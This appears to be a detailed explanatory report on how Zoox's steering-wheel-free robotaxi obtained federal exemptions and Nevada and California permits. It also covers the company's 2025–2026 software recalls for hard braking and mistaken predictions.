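NHTSA challenged the certification within weeks. Its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, dated 6 September 2022, demanded answers under oath, with penalties of up to $24,423 a day for failing to respond fully. NHTSA's regulations define a driver as the occupant sitting behind the steering controls, so the agency asked Zoox whether the car had a driver and, if so, who or what that was. It also asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front, since the car can drive in either direction. On wipers, it quoted a company tweet, "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue," which was posted before Zoox certified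 the vehicle as a passenger car.

The answers did not satisfy NHTSA, and on 3 March 2023 it opened a formal inquiry into the certification, covering 64 vehicles. In 2024 three NHTSA employees went to a Zoox facility in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. That December NHTSA sent Zoox a report listing apparent violations of eight standards.

NHTSA did not publish the report, but The Washington Post obtained it from state officials. The Post's story also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025). The inspectors found no brake pedal, mirrors, wipers or defoggers. They did not object to the missing steering wheel, because NHTSA had changed its rules on that in 2022. They also found that the windscreens were not made of the required type of glass, which has nothing to do with whether a human drives the car. Michael Brooks of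 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called this "a big screwup".

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, summed up Zoox's strategy as driving first and asking forgiveness later. The strategy largely worked. Zoox ran its cars on public roads from 2023 until August 2025 under its own certification, with no exemption conditions to meet and no federal limit on their number. NHTSA's closing summary of the inquiry, *ODI Resume* (2025), called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its cars instead of seeking an exemption, but recorded no penalty.

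### Permission to demonstrate

Zoox never accepted NHTSA's reading of the standards. When it asked for an exemption on 5 June 2025, it maintained that it had certified the cars in good faith and said it was applying to resolve the matter. NHTSA had made the application possible in April by opening its research and demonstration exemption programme to vehicles built in the United States. From 2016 to 2024, the agency had used the programme to exempt 347 imported automated vehicles.

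NHTSA granted the request on 4 August 2025 and closed the inquiry the same day. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the cars met all the standards. It had already taken certain 2023 model-year cars off public roads.

Zoox argued in its request that the law did not expressly forbid commercial activity under a demonstration exemption, but it offered not to take fares through its app. NHTSA made that offer a condition and also ruled out income from subscriptions. It limited Zoox to 50 cars on the road at a time until the company had submitted a full month of operating data, met with the agency and considered its feedback. The limit probably explains why Zoox opened in Las Vegas with a fleet of about that size. When the exemption ended, Zoox would have to export the cars, destroy them or certify that it would keep them off public roads.

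### The petition and the legal test

Zoox petitioned for commercial use on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving permission for demonstrations. It requested an exemption under Part 555 of the federal regulations, which lets a manufacturer sell or commercially deploy a limited number of vehicles that do not meet every standard.

NHTSA then asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle, the driving system and its operations. It opened the petition to public comment on 11 March 2026, the day Uber and Zoox announced their agreement. The comment period closed on 10 April, and the public docket eventually held 120 comments. NHTSA announced on 30 July that it had granted the exemption, which took effect the next day and runs to 31 July 2028.

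To get an exemption under 49 U.S.C. 30113, a manufacturer must qualify on at least one of four grounds. One is that complying with federal safety standards would cause substantial economic hardship to a company that has tried in good faith to comply. Zoox relied on a different ground, which required it to show that complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. 49 CFR 555.6(d) lists the evidence an applicant must submit on that ground.

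This wording required Zoox to show that its car was as safe overall as a compliant car, and that it could not sell that car while meeting the standards. The second claim was fairly easy to make, because a Zoox with a brake pedal, mirrors and a place for someone to use them would be a different vehicle. The first was harder, but the word "overall" lets a manufacturer fall short on one piece of equipment and make up for it elsewhere.

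NHTSA also had to find that the exemption served the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. Supporters focused on this point. In *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026), the American Council of the Blind backed commercial deployment "under strict federal safety monitoring" as part of its work on access to transport. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also filed in support.

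### The eight standards

Zoox needed exemptions from parts of eight standards and still has to meet the remaining requirements in each. The last column below lists what the inspectors found and the equipment that NHTSA has asked about or plans to reconsider for driverless cars.

| Standard | Subject | Where the Zoox car differs |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | No defogger for a driver's view |
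| 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | No wipers |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Probably the turn-signal control, which a steering wheel normally cancels |
| 111 | Rear visibility | No mirrors |
| 135 | Brakes | No brake pedal |
| 201 | Protection from hitting the interior | Probably the rules on sun visors |
| 205 | Window glass | Windscreen not made of the required type |
| 208 | Protection in a crash | Probably the warning labels |

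The braking standard is written for cars in which a driver presses a pedal. Zoox explained in its petition that it left the pedal out because no human will ever drive the car. Safety depends on how far the car travels before it stops, and a tester can measure that without a pedal by sending the command to the brakes electronically. If the car stops within the distance the standard allows, it brakes as well as a compliant car has to. In a 2022 letter to NHTSA, Zoox said that independent brakes and active suspension gave its car shorter stopping distances, but it included no figures.

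In June 2026, NHTSA proposed applying the same reasoning to all cars that a human can never drive. According to *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, manufacturers would no longer have to fit a hand or foot brake control, but their cars would still have to stop within the same distances under alternative tests. The agency said this would ensure that such cars "can physically stop when commanded".

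The stopping-distance test cannot establish more than that, because it does not include the time the software takes to decide to brake. At 45 mph, a car travels 66 feet every second, so if the software notices a pedestrian two seconds late, the car travels another 132 feet before it starts braking. The test also does not measure the effect of removing the brake pedal, which lets a person in an ordinary car stop it when the driving system fails to.

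Wipers keep the windscreen clear so that a driver can see the road in the rain. Nobody needs to look through the windscreen to drive a Zoox, so the company can argue that its sensor-clearing system serves the same purpose for the software and that wipers would not make the car safer.

This argument is sensible but harder to test than the one about brakes. An inspector can watch wipers clear a windscreen and assume that a licensed driver will recognise a cyclist through it. Even with a clean sensor, the car's software has to recognise the cyclist through spray and reflections, and no federal standard covers that ability. NHTSA reduces the risk by keeping the cars off the road in bad weather.

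Zoox would have to show that its windscreen glass protects passengers as well as the required glass would, or that other features such as the airbags make up the difference. Having no driver doesn't excuse the wrong glass, because passengers can still hit it in a crash.

NHTSA (2026) accepted Zoox's case on all eight standards in its notice granting the exemption. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026) that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately".

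### How many cars, and on what conditions

Zoox may commercially deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, or 5,000 in all. The yearly figure is the most the statute allows a manufacturer on this ground. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* gave the correct total, but some reports halved it, including Funk and O'Neil's *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (2026), which gave a limit of 2,500 over the two years. The difference does not yet affect Zoox, which has little more than 100 cars, but it would if the Hayward factory came anywhere near its planned output.

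NHTSA put many of the operating conditions in an Operational Authorization, a letter that it can revise without reopening the exemption. The law firm Baker Donelson explained in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* that a company can start work under an initial authorization and later ask for changes. If Zoox wanted to run its cars in heavier rain, for example, it could request a new letter instead of filing another petition. NHTSA can also tighten the terms if the cars perform badly. NHTSA said in its guidance that it would discuss conditions with an applicant before granting an exemption and would put each authorization in the public docket.

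Baker Donelson and Carrier Management described most of the conditions, and Carscoops (2026) added the public map:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must work in the United States.
- The cars may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight on their own.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report each month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the driving system disengages.
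- It must report incidents such as crashes within set times, and supply video and police reports.
- It must publish a map of where the cars operate.
- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk.
- It may not sell the cars to the public.

Several of these conditions resemble those for the free rides. The order to stop the fleet is the most drastic because it would remove every Zoox from the Uber app and Zoox's own app at once. NHTSA may also modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion, and Morrison said the agency could withdraw the exemption itself over major safety issues.

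The public may learn much less than NHTSA does. During the free rides, Zoox had to email monthly reports to the agency, but the permission letter did not require it to publish them. If that is still true, riders cannot look up how often the cars leave their lanes, although they can look up where the cars go.

### Cars built before the exemption

Most of the cars that Uber riders can now get would have been ineligible under the old rules, because an exemption applied only to vehicles built on or after the day it took effect. Zoox had 105 robotaxis on the road by July 2026, all built before its exemption took effect. Its demonstration permission was due to expire on 4 August. Without a rule change or an extension, Zoox would have had to take those cars out of service and start again with new ones.

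NHTSA removed the obstacle on 31 July, the day the exemption took effect, by issuing an interim final rule, which an agency puts into force before collecting public comments. The rule lets NHTSA decide which vehicles an exemption covers, including those already built. NHTSA later gave the public another 30 days to comment at the request of a carmakers' trade association.

*Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (Axios) reported that the decision cleared the way for Zoox to use its demonstration cars in a paid service. Zoox began charging for rides ten days after the rule appeared. The older cars still had to meet the same safety test to qualify for the exemption, but the change spared Zoox from replacing its whole fleet.

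### The complaint about missing data

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that lobbies for stricter road safety rules, objected that Zoox had not shown its cars could operate safely on public roads. Its general counsel, Peter Kurdock, told Funk and O'Neil that "there really was no data behind the promises". Taken literally, his claim is too strong, since Zoox sent NHTSA supporting appendices and later answered the agency's questions. But the public versions are redacted, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

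The complaint is much stronger when applied to driving. NHTSA wrote in its decision that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. It added that, in deciding on an exemption, "NHTSA has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance". Axios took this to mean that the agency must focus on the vehicle, such as whether it stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal.

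NHTSA's position makes sense because the test compares an exempted car with one that meets all the standards, and none of the standards measures how well software drives. A Waymo Jaguar with ordinary controls can meet all of them however well or badly its software drives. If NHTSA had required Zoox to prove that its software drove well, it would have asked more of Zoox than of Waymo.

But this only partly answers Kurdock, because he wanted evidence and NHTSA explained why it could not demand better performance. The statute also requires a finding on the public interest and lets the agency set the terms it considers appropriate. NHTSA had already used that power to get driving data in 2025, when it limited Zoox to 50 cars until it had a month of results. It could probably have tied the growth of the commercial fleet to similar evidence, and it may still do so through a later Operational Authorization.

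NHTSA found that the car was as safe as a compliant one but did not establish how its software compares with a human driver. The finding does not cover how reliably the software detects pedestrians or how often it brakes too late. Zoox had recalled the software that same month over its response to heavy smoke, a problem that none of the eight standards would have revealed. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, told The Washington Post that the findings of the 2024 inspection also did not address how safely the system could drive in traffic.

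Once the cars are in service, NHTSA has powers to respond to unsafe driving by investigating a defect, overseeing a recall or changing the exemption's conditions. These powers depend on someone noticing a problem, often after it has occurred on a public road. The monthly reports should help the agency notice problems sooner, and it has said it will use the data to develop a national standard. Crash reports are less useful for comparing Zoox with human drivers, because most companies do not report mileage with them.

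The transport unions went further than Kurdock and wanted NHTSA to reject the petition entirely. *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), by the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, accused the agency of "governing by exemption" and urged it to write enforceable rules for automated vehicles first. The federation's members include public transport workers, who have reason to worry about their jobs as well as safety. But its point about precedent is reasonable, because other companies with similar cars can now expect similar treatment.

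The federation also complained that Zoox had given too little detail about the conditions in which the cars could drive, how passengers would get out in an emergency, and how it would keep hackers out. The weather limits address part of the first complaint, and the car has an emergency door handle. None of the eight standards covers hacking. If NHTSA granted the petition, the unions wanted it to approve any change to the operating limits in advance. The Operational Authorization seems to come close to giving them that.

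### What it means for Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi that, like the Zoox car, has no steering wheel or pedals. At the time of the Zoox decision, Tesla had not asked for an exemption. The company was counting on certifying the car on its own as the government removed rules written for human drivers.

Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that the decision would help Tesla do this. Critics have long questioned Tesla's reliance on cameras without lidar or radar. NHTSA has now said that the standards do not measure the performance of a driving system, so doubts about the cameras should not stop Tesla from certifying that the car meets the standards.

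NHTSA objected to Zoox's certification over pedals, mirrors, wipers and glass, and the exemption excuses only Zoox from those rules. If Tesla certifies a car without a brake pedal while the standard still requires one, it will be in the same position as Zoox in 2022. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* noted that the brake proposal would benefit both companies. The rule change was still only a proposal when Zoox received its exemption.

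According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency had proposed changes to the rules on brakes, wipers and defrosting, but had only announced plans to propose changes to the rules on mirrors, lights, sun visors and warning labels. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla planned to leave out mirrors too, so changing the brake rule might not be enough.

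If Tesla can lawfully certify the Cybercab, it will face fewer restrictions than Zoox does now. It could build any number of Cybercabs without an Operational Authorization, a public map of its service or the monthly reports that Zoox's exemption requires. It would still have to report crashes, and NHTSA could still investigate defects. Zoox could avoid the exemption's conditions for new cars by certifying them under the revised standards, provided it also fitted glass that complies or NHTSA changed the glass rule. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes the revisions.

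### The planned driving standards

NHTSA also wants to write the first federal performance standards for automated driving. To gather data and speed up the work, it is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, run with an affiliate of the engineering standards body SAE. The standards would fill the gap NHTSA identified in the Zoox decision. Every manufacturer, including Zoox, Waymo and Tesla, would have to certify how its system drives as well as what equipment the car has. In future exemption cases, NHTSA could compare the applicant's driving system with those standards.

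These standards will be difficult to write. The law requires safety standards to be practicable and to use objective terms, so that different testers can reach the same result. Measuring a stopping distance is simple, but a driving test has to include pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. If the test uses only a few fixed scenes, companies can train their software to pass those even if it drives badly elsewhere.

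A draft House bill of May 2026 would take another approach for commercial vehicles, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. Manufacturers would have to document a safety case showing that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable human-driven one. A safety case could cover many more situations than a fixed set of tests, but regulators would have to judge a company's own argument and assumptions. The firm thought efforts in Congress had stalled for now.

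The consortium's three years end around mid-2029, a year after Zoox's exemption expires. NHTSA would then still have to turn the consortium's work into a binding rule. The changes to the equipment standards are further along. If NHTSA finishes those first, Zoox and Tesla could put unlimited numbers of cars without pedals on the road before any federal standard covers how the cars drive.

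## State permits in Nevada and California

The federal exemption covers the design of Zoox's car. States decide who may run a driverless car on their roads and who may carry passengers for money, so Zoox also needed a state's approval before it could charge passengers, Funk and O'Neil reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*. In both Nevada and California, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the driving and a second agency regulates the passenger service.

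### Nevada's two agencies

Nevada's DMV, which regulates automated driving technology, cleared Zoox to test on public roads in mid-2023, according to Vegas Inc's *Robotaxis green-lighted to hit Las Vegas roads*. That June, the robotaxi began carrying employees near Zoox's facilities at about 35 mph. Companies must report any traffic incident to the DMV within 10 days, according to *Tesla’s robotaxi plans for Nevada move forward with testing permit*.

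The second agency is the Nevada Transportation Authority, a three-member commission that also licenses limousines, movers and tow trucks. A company that sells rides in driverless cars needs a permit from the Authority as an "autonomous vehicle network company". *NRS 706B.130* (2021), a section of the Nevada Revised Statutes, lets the permit holder use an app or dispatch centre to connect passengers to a fully autonomous vehicle. The Authority must issue the permit within 30 days once an application is complete and the applicant meets the requirements.

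Those requirements are lighter than the ones for other carriers because state law forbids the Authority to apply its taxi and limousine rules to robotaxi companies. For its August meeting, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) drafted an order that limited a small limousine company to four cars, after finding that there was enough demand for its service and that it would not unreasonably harm other carriers. The draft order for Uber's subsidiary, on the same agenda, allowed 1,000 cars and contained neither finding.

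### Zoox's own permit

Zoox charges fares in its own app under its own Nevada permit. According to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025), published that January, Zoox wanted to run up to 100 vehicles in the first 12 months. While the application was pending, the Authority gave Zoox interim permission to carry passengers. The Authority's *Order and Permit* (2025), dated 18 June, limited the company to 65 vehicles and "free rides only".

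By August 2025 the Authority had heard the full application. Its spokeswoman said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal (*Zoox’s Las Vegas robotaxi service moved closer to reality with federal exemption*) that Zoox would get a permit for paid rides once it filed several outstanding items. The Authority amended the permit in July 2026 to allow paid fares and up to 100 vehicles (Gioino, 2026, *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits*). The delay probably had little effect on Zoox, since it could not have charged fares without the federal exemption, which arrived at the end of July.

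Nevada's limit of 100 cars is far below the federal limit of 2,500 a year, so Zoox will reach it first. According to Gioino, Zoox was running roughly 50 cars on the Strip in August, about half of Nevada's limit.

### Uber's permit for 1,000 cars

The much larger permit belongs to Aviari Services, a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber, which applied for it on 10 July 2026. The Authority's commissioners unanimously approved the application on 20 August, along with applications from Waymo for 1,000 cars and Tesla for 5,000.

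That makes 7,000 cars. Ranked News' *Tesla, Uber, and Waymo all get the OK* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report, gave 8,000. It also linked Aviari's 1,000 cars to Uber's partnerships with Motional and Zoox, but Aviari's draft order names neither partner. The figures are limits for the first 12 months, and a Tesla engineer said the company would be "extremely happy" to reach half of its limit.

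The draft order set conditions that Aviari had to meet before it could receive the permit. It had to:

- file an affidavit for each vehicle about its safety inspection, and an annual inspection report
- give the Authority its rates before offering rides
- provide the insurance that state law requires
- notify the Authority when its customer app was finished, so that staff could review it
- pay any outstanding fees

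The Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) listed other duties that continue once service begins: crash reports, inspection and repair records, and a 24-hour emergency contact for first responders. The companies also need approval before changing their service area or operating conditions.

Aviari had until about 18 December, 120 days from the order, to meet the first set of conditions. It had very likely met them by the beginning of that month, because Motional, which has no consumer app, began driverless rides through Uber on 2 December, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). Motional does not appear to have had its own permit in August. The Authority numbers these permits in order, and Zoox had number 1, Tesla 2 and Aviari 4, which leaves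 only number 3, presumably for Waymo.

### Which permit covers a Zoox booked on Uber

A Zoox car on an Uber trip could fall under either Zoox's permit or Aviari's. The wording of the statute suggests that Aviari's applies, because Uber's app connects the passenger to the car. But Zoox owns and runs the car, and already has a permit to carry paying passengers in it.

If Uber trips count under Aviari's 1,000-car permit, Zoox might be able to put more than 100 cars in Las Vegas by assigning some of them to Uber. If every Zoox car counts towards Zoox's own 100-car limit, Aviari's permit doesn't let Zoox add any, and Uber can fill that permit only with cars from Motional or another partner.

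Aviari's permit would also make Uber responsible for inspection papers on cars that Uber does not maintain, so it would have to rely on Zoox for those papers.

### The taxi companies' protest

The commissioners approved the three applications at an ordinary business meeting. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) allowed them to vote on all three at once and gave each member of the public three minutes to comment. On 13 August, the last day for objections, seven taxi companies and the firm that manages them had filed a protest and a petition to join the case as a party. They wanted a hearing at which they could present evidence against Aviari. Vaughn Hartung, the Authority's chairman, turned them down the next day.

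The taxi companies, which run more than 1,000 cabs, first objected to the number of robotaxis proposed. Nevada authorises about 3,530 taxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and limits them on the theory that too many cause congestion and poor service. Aviari and Tesla together wanted 6,000 cars. The companies argued that taxis lose every passenger who takes a robotaxi, and that it would be unfair for the state to cap taxis while leaving robotaxis almost unrestricted. They also pointed out that regulation fixes their fares.

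Hartung replied that the taxi limit and the duty to protect "sound economic conditions" both come from the chapter of state law that he was forbidden to apply. His reply is hard to fault, because the legislature chose the unequal treatment, and the taxi companies' real dispute is with the legislature. Two days after the Zoox deal, *Robotaxis Partnering With Uber in Las Vegas This Summer* (Derek P, 2026) promoted a petition asking city and state leaders to review the effect on workers before robotaxis expanded. That concern is also one for the legislature, because the robotaxi law does not make jobs a ground for refusing a permit.

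In their safety objection, the taxi companies cited Waymo's recall of nearly 3,900 cars after some drove into closed highway work zones, Waymo cars stranded in crowds in San Francisco on 4 July, and a federal investigation of Tesla's cameras. None of this involved Zoox or Motional. The taxi companies also admitted that they didn't know how Aviari planned to operate, so Hartung could fairly say that they had found nothing wrong with this applicant.

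But better evidence might not have helped the petitioners. Hartung had ruled in July, when he rejected a similar petition against Waymo, that even an applicant's own safety record is not a criterion for a first permit. The Authority checks that the application is complete and meets the listed requirements, and can suspend or revoke the permit later. Hartung left questions about the driving technology to the DMV. NHTSA had said that it has no performance requirements for automated driving systems. So of the three agencies that Zoox and Uber deal with in Las Vegas, only Nevada's DMV has clear authority to set requirements for the driving itself before service begins.

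### Who can challenge a permit

The taxi companies had requested Aviari's application under public records rules but had not received any of it when they filed their protest. The Authority had promised a response by 14 August, six days before the vote. Hartung ruled that the records request was a separate matter and did not entitle the companies to a delay or a chance to add to their protest.

Hartung also ruled that an objector can become a party only at a hearing. Because he had refused to hold one, nobody could become a party, and the Authority's rules allow only a party to ask it to reconsider a decision. In its 2025 notice of Zoox's application, however, the Authority had invited anyone with a "direct and substantial interest" to petition to intervene. In the same notice, it based its jurisdiction on the section of law that Hartung later said he could not apply.

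Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate in New York, ran into this rule after the vote. Her power wheelchair weighs 388 pounds and does not fold, and she asked the Authority to reconsider Waymo's approval until the company explained how it would serve people like her. The Authority replied that someone who was not a party could only go to court. In *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (Corbin Girnus, 2026), Brickl calls the barriers "deliberate and circular".

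Nevada law requires robotaxi companies to have a policy against disability discrimination. A company without an accessible car must direct the passenger to a provider that has one, "if available". Uber is better placed than Waymo to meet this modest duty because it already offers wheelchair-accessible vehicles in several large cities. Brickl gave Uber credit for that but found no evidence that Aviari's own cars would take a wheelchair like hers. A Zoox almost certainly would not take one, because it has no ramp or lift.

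The commissioners also had a letter of support from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which wrote that 417 people died in Nevada crashes in 2024, a third of them in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver. The group backed regulated robotaxis as an alternative to driving drunk, but took no position on whose technology the state should approve. The argument is relevant to the Strip, where plenty of visitors drink, though many of them would otherwise take an Uber or a taxi rather than drive.

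### The county and the airport

A Clark County spokesperson told Gioino that the county does not authorise robotaxis, but that the cars affect its fire department, its business licensing office and the airport. The county was still working out how to handle them.

The county does control Harry Reid International Airport. The permits approved in August include the airport in the service area, but the three companies need authorisation from the county's Department of Aviation to pick up or drop off passengers there. Zoox presumably needed the same authorisation before it began airport trips in September, although neither Zoox nor the county has published the terms.

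If the county authorises companies one at a time, Zoox's permission may not cover trips that Uber sells. That might explain why reports of the Uber launch mentioned the Strip and downtown but not the airport.

### What California requires

In California, the DMV regulates the driving and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. Each issues permits in stages, from testing with a safety driver to charging for driverless rides. Nuro, another of Uber's partners, is in the early stages. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California* reported that the company had obtained the CPUC's Drivered Pilot permit, for carrying passengers with a safety driver on board.

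Zoox is further along, as the table shows. Its position in the middle row is an inference from the service it runs.

| Service | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Zoox's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rides with a safety driver | Testing with a driver | Drivered Pilot | Already past this stage in San Francisco |
| Free rides without a driver | Driverless testing | Driverless Pilot | Must hold both, since it has carried the public in San Francisco since November 2025 |
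| Paid rides without a driver | Deployment | Driverless Deployment | Did not yet have permission to charge at the end of July 2026 |

Zoox therefore needs the two permits in the last row before it can charge for rides. Soar's *SFCTA reports Waymo permit at SFO*, a summary of a San Francisco transport meeting in autumn 2025, reported that Zoox had no approval for commercial service in the city. When Zoox received the federal exemption in July 2026, it was still working with California's regulators to meet the requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. It is unclear how far either application has progressed since then.

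California's DMV approves a car for deployment only if it meets federal standards or has an exemption from NHTSA, and the CPUC requires the DMV's approval before it issues its own deployment permit. Zoox could not get its exemption until 30 July 2026, so California could not have approved deployment before then.

### The Los Angeles plan

Zoox was already testing in Los Angeles in March 2026. Offering free rides to employees, families and friends late in the year allows it to start before it has permission to charge. Those rides need only the kind of permits that Zoox already uses in San Francisco, provided the agencies extend them to Los Angeles. The paid service planned for 2027 needs both deployment permits. The launch date on Uber also depends on those permits, unless the companies offer free rides.

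Zoox's schedule for Los Angeles is tight compared with its record in Las Vegas, where it took 27 months to go from the first employee rides in the robotaxi to a public service, and another 11 months to start charging. In Los Angeles, it plans to do both in well under a year. This is possible because its software and car are more mature now and it no longer has to wait for federal regulators. But Los Angeles will be a new city for the robotaxi, and two state agencies must approve the paid service.

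A delay would also shorten the time Zoox has to make the service profitable. If Zoox starts carrying Uber riders in Los Angeles in mid-2027, it will have about 13 months before its federal exemption expires and it needs a renewal or a change in the federal rules.

### How the two states compare

Nevada has been much quicker with recent applicants than with Zoox, the first company through the process. Zoox waited a year and a half from the notice of its application to its permit for paid rides, while Aviari was approved 41 days after it applied and Tesla after 78. In June 2026 Tesla had interim permission for only 10 cars, and Gioino suggested that the Authority was using Zoox's gradual growth as a model for others. The day after her article appeared, the commissioners raised Tesla's limit to 5,000.

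For Zoox, the gap between the states has been smaller. Its employees first rode in the robotaxi in California, in early 2023, and public service opened there only ten weeks after it did in Las Vegas. The main difference began in August 2026, when Zoox started charging for rides in Nevada but not in California. A few months is too short a time to call California slow, particularly since it requires two approvals in sequence.

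California makes more information public than Nevada does. The CPUC collects figures from robotaxi companies and releases some of them, and the Tesla news site Teslarati used its data to report that Waymo had 1,429 vehicles in the state. In Nevada, Hartung upheld all of Waymo's redactions to its application after reading the full version in private. Companies must also report crashes to the Authority, but the conditions announced in August include no requirement to publish those reports, so people in Las Vegas may have more trouble finding a company's driving record than the terms of its permit.

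Local governments have little authority over robotaxis in either state. Staff told a San Diego committee in November 2025 that cities have "almost no authority" over robotaxi services, according to minutes from San Diego MTS (2025), the local transit agency. Clark County is in a similar position in Nevada. Airports are the main exception, because their operators can refuse access or grant it in stages. San Francisco's airport first let Waymo test only with safety drivers, with driverless trips possible later. Los Angeles city officials will probably have little say over whether Zoox's cars arrive in 2027, but the city owns its main airport and could restrict access there.

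## Five Zoox software recalls, 2025 to 2026

NHTSA's exemption set no standard for how well Zoox's software drives, so the agency deals with bad driving mainly after it happens, through investigations and recalls. Zoox issued five software recalls between March 2025 and July 2026. NHTSA recorded no deaths in the incidents that led to them, and the injuries it described were minor.

### How a software recall works

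A software recall is a formal report to NHTSA of a safety defect in driving software. The usual remedy is an update, so the cars don't have to go to a garage. Zoox owns and runs every vehicle that uses its software, so it has no other owners or dealers to notify and can update the whole fleet in a day or two. Some of the paperwork is still written for private owners. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), a letter acknowledging the latest recall, notes that the update is free and gives a hotline number for owners.

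Most of the details below are Zoox's account of its own mistakes, because manufacturers write the recall reports that NHTSA publishes. Under Part 573 of the federal regulations, a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of deciding that it affects safety. At Zoox, a safety committee makes that decision. Because the deadline runs from the decision rather than the incident, a company can dispute a case for months and still report on time, as Zoox did with its first recall.

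### March 2025: unexpected hard braking

On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test car was driving itself in Las Vegas with a safety driver on board when a motorcyclist behind it accelerated, apparently to overtake. The software braked hard for a cyclist beside the car, and the motorcycle rear-ended the car. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up fast behind another Zoox test car and crossed from the left of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and this motorcycle also rear-ended the car. Both cars were converted Toyota Highlanders, and NHTSA recorded minor injuries in each crash.

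Shepardson and Sophia (2025) explained the two faults. In the first, the software was too cautious when the traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the crosswalk next to the car. In the second, a motorcycle or bicycle was approaching quickly from behind. Braking was a particularly bad response to this because it closes the gap and can cause the collision the software predicted. Claims Journal reported in May 2024 that NHTSA was most worried about the people behind, who could not reasonably anticipate a sudden stop.

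Zoox introduced temporary measures within a day of each crash. NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May and demanded information at the end of the month. Zoox updated the software in its test cars on 30 July and in its driverless robotaxis on 7 November. According to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025), some of the robotaxis ran similar software, although only test cars had crashed.

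Zoox and NHTSA then disagreed about whether any of this was a defect. In its chronology for NHTSA, Zoox said it had told the agency that the situations were unlikely and the harm slight. It also said that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024. The two sides met repeatedly through the winter. Zoox filed the recall on 13 March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position", more than four months after it had finished updating the cars and almost 11 months after the first crash.

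NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the summary that closed the case on 31 March, that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, two more than Zoox's chronology lists. All four involved a "vulnerable road user", a term that covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. One of the two extra collisions has a lower report number than the April crashes, so it probably happened earlier. The other did not meet the criteria for a federal crash report. Zoox may still have been right that the problem stopped after April 2024, but four collisions make it harder to accept that the risk was too small to count as a defect.

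NHTSA closed the case partly because Zoox's data showed that the update had resolved these braking incidents. Injuries to safety drivers suggest that abrupt braking remained common in robotaxi testing more generally. A TechCrunch review of federal workplace records, summarised by Gizmodo in August 2026, found more than 20 injuries reported by Waymo and Zoox. Many involved hard braking or quick changes of direction, and the injuries included whiplash, sprains and back pain. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that some test drivers needed months off work. The total combines both companies, and Waymo tests on a much larger scale, so it can't show whether Zoox's braking improved after the update.

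### April 2025: a wrong prediction about a car at a driveway

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox filed a recall on 25 April, and a later version of the recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), gives a day-by-day account.

The fault could occur when a car crept out of a driveway at right angles to the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. Zoox's software could make what the company called an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi then planned its path based on that prediction, and could correct the error too late to avoid the car.

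A "confident" prediction can lead the planning software to choose a path that is safe only if the prediction is right. When a car edges out of a driveway, the prediction software might give it a 60% chance of pulling out and a 40% chance of stopping. The planner then has to allow for both, as a human driver would by slowing down or moving over. If the chance of pulling out is put at 98%, the planner may choose a path behind the car, which could be blocked if the car stops instead. These figures are illustrative, as Zoox did not publish the actual ones.

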